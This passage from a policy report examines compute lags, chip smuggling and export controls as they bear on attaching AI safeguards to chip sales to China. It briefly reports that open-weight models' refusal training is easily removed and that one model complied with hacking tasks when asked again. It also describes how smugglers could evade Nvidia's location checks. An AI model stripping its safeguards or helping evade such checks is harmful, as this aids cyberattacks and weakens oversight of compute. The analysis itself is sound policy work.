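g is the follower's growth rate, so setting it to 5 assumes that Chinese developers expand their training runs as fast as American ones. If their runs grow only as fast as China's stock of chips, g is 1.6 and the lag for K = 25 is about two years.

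| Compute ratio K | Lag if the follower's runs grow 5× a year | Lag if they grow 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 18 months |
| 25 | 14 months | 25 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 35 months |

Because the formula takes the logarithm of K, large errors in the ratio have modest effects. Doubling K adds about three months in the middle column and about five in the right-hand one. Tighter export controls therefore gain only a few months each time they halve the follower's compute.

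The formula can also estimate how long enforcement would hold for each year's frontier capability, using the ratio of the pool needed to the pool available. If a company gathers 3% of the chips in China, the pool grows 1.6 times a year, frontier runs grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the company could reach the 2025 frontier after about 9 months, the 2026 frontier after about 17 months and the 2027 frontier after about 26. The delay lengthens because frontier runs grow faster than the pool. If they grew only 1.6 times a year, the delay would stay at 9 months.

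### Testing the formula on open-weight models

The best available test uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest ones in 2026 came from Chinese companies with far less compute than their American rivals. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lag by three to seven months, depending on the date and the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of them with private test questions.

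| Measure | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| General capability index, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Cyber index, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Cyber tests, models of January to September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 |
| Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.2, overall | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | CAISI | 4 |
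| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

All of these are shorter than the 14 months the formula gives for a ratio of 25. The four-month average for general capability may be too short. It corresponds to a gap of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. Epoch AI compares that to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In the same data, the Chinese open models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 reached GPT-5's August 2025 score of 150.0 in April 2026, eight months later. Private benchmarks also show longer lags, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public tests.

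Even eight months leaves a discrepancy. With g × a = 15, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 2.5, and a seven-month lag to a ratio of about 5. A 25-fold disadvantage has therefore had the effect of a 2.5- to 5-fold one, so something else has given the followers the equivalent of five to ten times as much compute.

Pairs of individual models support the same conclusion. The next table uses Epoch AI's FLOP estimates to compare American models with Chinese models that later equalled or beat them on the ECI. The Chinese model's compute already includes any growth, so only the algorithmic gain a can explain the difference, and the predicted lag is ln K / ln a.

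| American model | Chinese model that matched it | Compute ratio | Actual lag, months | Predicted, a = 3 | Predicted, a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8 | 3 | 23 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3-235B | 31 | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 7 | 49 | 13 |

Algorithmic progress cannot account for lags this short, even at the highest published rate. Part of the difference is noise of the kind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes. The scores have intervals several points wide, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 is also a poor comparison point, because GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. But these three errors would explain the whole difference only if they were all large and in the same direction.

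### Why followers stay close

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute compete. It finds that the strongest explanation is distillation, used loosely to mean training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens that way, while distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion.

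In the strict form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) measured how much compute this saves for small models. Its student with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.8 × 10²² FLOP to pre-train, while two ordinary models of about the same size took 1.7 × 10²² and 5.6 × 10²². Producing the teacher's probabilities took another 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, shared among three students. With a third of that added to the student's total, the ordinary models took only 1.3 and 4.4 times as much compute as the student.

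Training the teacher took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than training all its students combined. A Chinese company that copies an American model does not have to train the teacher, but it usually sees only the model's text and not its token probabilities, so it probably learns less from each answer.

Distillation has limits that affect the threshold. Smaller student models lose more of the teacher's ability, and the loss varies by skill. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8% and 49.1%. Distillation also cannot lift a student past the frontier, and it works only while leading developers let outsiders query their best models. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

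Narrow models are the main concern for misuse, because a developer that wants a single dangerous skill may need much less compute than any of the thresholds above. Matching GPT-5 at everything takes more compute because it requires broad knowledge, which is hard to fit into a small model.

Rented chips explain another part. The ratio of 25 compares Huawei with Nvidia, but Chinese developers do not train only on Huawei chips. At the end of 2025, they could use about 14% of the world's compute, including chips abroad, compared with 72% in the United States. That ratio is about 5, for which the formula gives a lag of seven months. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax does all its R&D on cloud services and that Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. If the November rule on remote access works, the ratio should rise towards 25 and the measured lag should lengthen, though models trained before the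 deadline will mask the effect for some months.

Shared methods also help followers catch up. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But leading companies read the followers' papers too, and Epoch AI doubts that copying favours the followers enough to offset a tenfold gap.

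If these advantages together are worth a factor of five to ten, a follower needs only 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to match a capability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. At a 3% share, the threshold is 0.6 to 1.1 million H100e, below China's stock at the end of 2025. Kimi K2.5, for example, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have occupied about 1,900 H100e for 100 days, or 0.1% of that stock. On this evidence, enforcement would already have failed for the general capabilities of mid-2025, so a condition imposed now can cover only capabilities that followers have not yet reached.

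### IAPS's threshold of 25,000 chips a year

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, was an early attempt to set a threshold for how much smuggling would partly defeat the export controls. It set the threshold, "somewhat arbitrarily", at more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations. OpenAI had reportedly used about that many A100s to train GPT-4, and Grunewald and Aird thought this supply would sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about five years.

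The figure of 25,000 A100s was reasonable at the time, since at 35% utilisation that many chips would perform GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 89 days. Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to grow along with the compute for leading models.

A chip threshold is useful only for a specified date and capability. By 2025, 25,000 H100s no longer fit either of the thresholds above. That many chips can perform about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-5 but only a seventh of the compute used to train Grok 4. The figure was also far too high for a fixed capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training a model as good as GPT-4 would take about 260 H100e in 2026.

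IAPS also assumes that a single laboratory gets every smuggled chip. If one laboratory could gather only 10%, smuggling would have to reach 250,000 chips a year to supply it with the same number. Epoch AI later estimated that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, an average of 233,000 a year, so smuggling alone came close even to this higher threshold.

Grunewald and Aird thought enforcement was unlikely to fail in 2025. If smugglers aimed at large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures, their central estimate was 5,500 smuggled chips that year, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of passing 25,000. Grunewald and Tim Fist later estimated that 140,000 were smuggled in 2024 alone. The central forecast was far too low even though its interval was very wide, which is a reason to treat the smuggling inputs in any threshold calculation with caution.

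### Why one published model is enough

Publishing a model's weights makes a weakest-link failure permanent. AISI explains that developers of closed models can monitor users, ban accounts, improve their safeguards and withdraw a model. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few protections that remain when the weights are copied, and anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily.

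Recent open models were released with weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks but complied when testers asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing software exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

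Misusing such a model takes almost none of the pool. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it also tested. Suppliers could have refused only the compute used for training, which the developer has to gather just once.

A published model also lowers the threshold for the next developer. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the Italian technology site noze, quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Another company could do similar post-training on the same published base without paying for pre-training, so a developer far below the threshold can get most of a capability from one above it.

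The number of developers that a scheme must cover is also growing. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As an illustration, if ten developers could build a dangerous model and each had an independent 10% chance of publishing it without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

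Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed models, though Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek-R1. A developer not bound by any conditions can still do harm by serving a model carelessly, even if it keeps the weights private, but it can correct its safeguards later and Beijing can order it to. For a given pool of chips, the damage from failed enforcement therefore depends heavily on whether developers publish their weights, which chip suppliers do not control.

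## How the pool responds to conditions and controls

A forecast of the unconditioned pool has to assume some policy, because the pool changes when the policy does. If Washington blocks a sale, the buyer may order from Huawei, rent chips abroad, pay a smuggler or go without. A buyer who finds a safeguards condition too expensive has the same options.

### Three powers over chips

The United States and its allies have three different powers over compute, which people often treat as a single policy when they argue about export controls.

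| Power | How governments use it | Part of the pool it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Refusing licences for sales and rentals | Licensed imports, rented compute and, in part, smuggling |
| Capping Chinese production | Withholding HBM, chipmaking machines and access to foreign factories | Chinese-made chips |
| Attaching safeguards | Supplying only developers who meet set terms | Chips that a willing buyer takes on those terms |

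Denying chips makes it harder to attach safeguards, because a government can impose them only on sales it allows. Limiting Huawei's production makes this easier, because a developer who can get few chips from Huawei will accept more conditions to get foreign ones.

In November 2026, Washington used the first two powers together, restricting rentals and making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

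### Do controls build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2026 that US export policy had "already largely backfired", with Nvidia's share of the Chinese market down to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump made a similar point on 20 November, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he wants to sell China only "older chips". His Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours sales, while his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish.

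On this view, customers who can't buy US chips buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei spends the revenue on developing better chips until China no longer needs American ones. McGuire and Epoch AI reply that even with more money, Huawei can't make many more chips while controls on memory and chipmaking tools hold back Chinese factories.

Huawei can't meet demand for its AI chips, and prices have risen by about 20% for the 950PR and 60% for the 950DT. When a supplier has sold out, extra customers mostly raise its prices. An H200 sold to China in 2026 would therefore have added almost a full H100e to Chinese compute, because Huawei would have sold its own chips anyway. For the same reason, the rise Huawei expects in its AI chip revenue, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, supports Nvidia's position less than it first seems to.

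Huawei also expects less revenue from all its AI chips in 2026 than China was spending each year on the H20s they are supposed to replace. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s between 2024 and April 2025, or at least $13 billion a year.

Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because higher prices can pay for factories. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold in two years and that Huawei is adding two plants of its own. Some of this would have happened without the latest controls. XMC, for example, began building its HBM line in early 2024, months before the US restricted HBM.

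To estimate how large the effect would have to be, we can assume that denying chips brings each year of China's forecast production forward by one year, starting in 2027. The figures are in millions of H100e.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast of Chinese output | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Output if it arrives a year early | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Extra compute since the start of 2027 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

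McGuire's scenario of open H200 sales, with 3 million chips in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, would have given China 7.5 million H100e by the end of 2027. Denying China these chips would add more compute than those two years of sales only if it sped up Chinese production by a full year and kept it ahead until 2030. This comparison covers only the size of the pool, and leaves out Nvidia's other point that customers who depend on American chips have something to lose.

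Software may matter more than revenue. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Engineers who have to use Ascends learn to use them well. The software gains in the Shenzhen case helped a training run almost as much as tripling the number of chips would have. If controls make such work routine, they could raise China's training capacity without adding chips, and production figures would not show the increase.

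### Beijing's own limits on purchases

Beijing has also kept American chips out, first the H20 and then most H200s. Tom's Hardware describes a deadlock over the H200, in which US rules required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. For a time Nvidia had licences and orders but had not shipped any H200s. Its later sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter show that the deadlock eased, at least for a while.

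McGuire called Beijing's refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, since Chinese firms needed any compute they could find. Washington then offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, but Beijing still held back. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. But the longer the refusal lasts, the more it looks like a policy of giving up compute for self-reliance. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are real, they equal about two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

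Bessent has described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chinese developers may still want the H200, since they rent about a million H100e abroad and dealers in smuggled chips can charge up to twice the manufacturer's price.

Beijing's limits on chip purchases weaken Nvidia's case, because Chinese regulators create some of Huawei's guaranteed demand, and that demand would exist even if Washington approved every sale. The limits also complicate a safeguards scheme, which depends on selling chips that Beijing may not let its companies buy.

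### How Chinese firms reacted to the November rule

The rule on remote access suddenly threatened a large source of compute, which made it a rare natural test. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, The Straits Times reports, citing people familiar with the plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Half of that is about $2.2 billion, almost a fifth of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, but none of the three has settled on an amount while they wait to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

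This is the diversion of money to Chinese chipmakers that Nvidia warned about. But the same sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. If Chinese chips were a full substitute, the companies could change suppliers and spend as much as before, but Reuters' sources say domestic factories can't keep pace with demand.

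The effect also depends on what the chips are for. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and needs a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer, and predicted that the controls would "speed up" China's chip industry in the long run.

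Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, sounded more confident. He said that chips from the company's T-Head unit could already support training very large models and that production would ramp up in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu has a reason to praise its chips. He also warned that the rule would affect Alibaba's products in 2027, and CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that it could affect the company's plans for data centres abroad.

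So far the reactions fit both sides of the dispute, but over different periods. The rule cuts training compute now. It also raises orders for Chinese chips, which will add to the pool only when factories can produce them. Three weeks of company statements can't show how large the later increase will be.

### When a condition is too strict

Suppose a supplier offers each of five Chinese developers 100,000 H100e in return for safeguards. A developer that refuses can get 40,000 H100e of Chinese chips instead. From the least to the most dependent developer, the difference is worth $200 million, $400 million, $600 million, $800 million and $1 billion. Each developer accepts if the safeguards cost it less than the difference is worth to it, counting testing, slower releases and lost customers.

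| Cost of the safeguards | Developers that accept | New compute under conditions, H100e | New unconditioned compute, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 | 500,000 | 0 |
| $300 million | 4 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| $700 million | 2 | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| No sales at any price | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |

A condition that costs $300 million still covers four of the five developers, but the fifth now has 40,000 H100e free of conditions. At 35% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough on the estimates above for a follower to match the general capabilities of mid-2025. Stricter terms for the other four don't protect anyone from the fifth. Under the weakest-link rule, the supplier therefore can't go beyond what the least dependent capable developer will accept, which here is just under $200 million.

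In 2026 and 2027, Chinese factories mostly can't supply developers that turn down American chips, although the example assumes they can. Such a developer has to outbid another Chinese buyer. The pool stays the same size, but one developer holds more of it, which is almost as bad for enforcement. Over several years, the extra orders also help pay for new factories, and the pool grows.

The terms would also have to require safeguards for every model the developer trains, on any hardware. If they apply only to models trained on the American chips, a developer can use those chips to serve its customers and train a model without safeguards on the Chinese chips this frees up.

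### Offering more chips in exchange for safeguards

An offer of extra chips is most attractive to developers who are short of compute, as much of the Chinese industry is in late 2026. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to Reuters, and Moonshot has warned of similar delays. The offer will be worth less once T-Head, Huawei and CXMT expand, so the US side will probably have a stronger bargaining position in 2027 than in 2029.

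Selling the chips is a risky way to make the trade because nobody can take them back. If a supplier delivers 50,000 H100e a quarter and the developer breaks the terms after a year, the developer keeps 200,000 H100e. Smaller instalments reduce this loss but make the offer less attractive.

A supplier can end access to rented chips if the developer breaks the terms, leaving only the models already trained beyond its control. Renting also fits Beijing's instruction to keep Nvidia hardware overseas. The November rule already requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies, so the US Commerce Department could in principle grant licences to developers that meet minimum safeguards. These licences could cover about a million H100e of existing rentals.

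There are two main obstacles. Trump has said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, which would leave the business to foreign operators over whom Washington has less control. Developers also have to believe that their access to chips will last. A developer that expects to lose access in the next political crisis will keep ordering from Huawei whatever it signs, and it has good reason to expect this because Washington banned, licensed and restricted chips in turn in 2025 and 2026.

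### Chips already delivered

Time removes delivered chips slowly. At a loss of 5% a year, half of a stock is still running after 13 years.

Refusing to repair China's foreign chips would shrink the stock slightly faster. China held about 915,000 H100e of these chips at the end of 2025, based on ChinaTalk's figures. If 5% fail each year, about 710,000 H100e will be left at the end of 2030. If the lack of servicing doubles the failure rate, about 540,000 will be left. The difference of 170,000 H100e is less than 1% of the central forecast for chips in China that year. Huawei services its own chips, so the refusal would not affect them.

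Suppliers can't easily add conditions after a sale either, because a delivered chip runs without their permission. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A government that wants to enforce conditions on hardware it sells therefore has to put them in the chip or the contract before delivery, and it is too late to do this for the chips already in China.

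### Nvidia's location checks

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to less than 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026 alone.

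Each data centre chip carries a digital certificate from the factory. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese news story, explains that the software collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs it with the certificate and sends it to Nvidia's servers. The delay shows the maximum distance to the chip, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply returns within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip moved from Malaysia to southern China, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Malaysia. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, since network congestion also causes delay.

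UDN's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Taiwanese news story, notes that the system has no built-in GPS tracker or remote off switch and is not enough by itself for Nvidia to catch smugglers. It runs on the customer's servers, so a smuggler can remove it. The chip would then stop reporting, which is useful evidence if someone has a list of chips that should be reporting and looks for the missing ones. With such a list, Nvidia might have noticed much sooner that about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were not at its sites.

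A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Johor through a foreign shell company, every chip stays where it should be. UDN reports that Nvidia is asking neoclouds for assurances about remote users, but those assurances depend on the operators' honesty. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the US Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". At the same hearing, he said he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

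### Agreements that would cover Chinese-made chips

None of these measures applies to chips that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and Chinese companies run. Beijing can impose safeguards on the users of every chip in China, including smuggled ones, so an agreement in which both governments require the same minimum safeguards would cover nearly the whole pool. Each side would want evidence that the other was enforcing them, and some of that evidence could come from the chips.

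Inspectors could get that evidence by monitoring the factories. If they know how many wafers go in, they can estimate how many AI chips come out, using the same arithmetic as outside analysts. But a small error in the wafer count leads to a large error in compute. A logic wafer yields about 13.6 H100e of Ascend 950s. If SMIC hid 5% of 80,000 advanced wafers a month among its phone-chip wafers, they would yield about 650,000 H100e a year, three quarters of Huawei's 2026 output.

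Memory is harder to hide because it takes far more wafers. Epoch AI forecasts that one HBM wafer will support about 1.8 H100e in 2028, so the same 650,000 H100e would need about 360,000 wafers, half of CXMT's HBM output that year. Inspectors who counted only HBM could miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 chips and appears not to use HBM. They would also need to monitor the packaging plants, where every AI chip gets its memory, whatever the type.

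Factory inspections would also miss smuggled chips and chips that already exist, including about 2 million H100e of Chinese-made chips by the end of 2026. Inspectors would need a complete list of factories, and Tom's Hardware says the ownership of Huawei's new plants is unclear.

The other approach is to register chips and check their locations, as Fleet Intelligence does for some of Nvidia's. Huawei would have to build signing keys into its chips, and the United States would have to trust those keys. Large sites are easier to check because they are visible in satellite images. A register would do little against small training runs, since a run like Kimi K2.5's needs only about 1,900 H100e and no register will be accurate enough to show that so few are missing. An agreement of this kind could realistically cover the largest runs, where new dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear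 first, but not copies of what others have already published.

US–China talks have not come close to this. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

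Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would contain or when talks on them would begin. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi also wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Inspections would be a much bigger step for both countries, because Beijing would have to open its chip factories to foreigners and would probably demand access to American data centres in return. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

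Chip controls are the most obvious thing Washington could trade for such access, but the two governments do not seem to have made progress on them. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention the controls. The November rule took effect the day the two presidents met.
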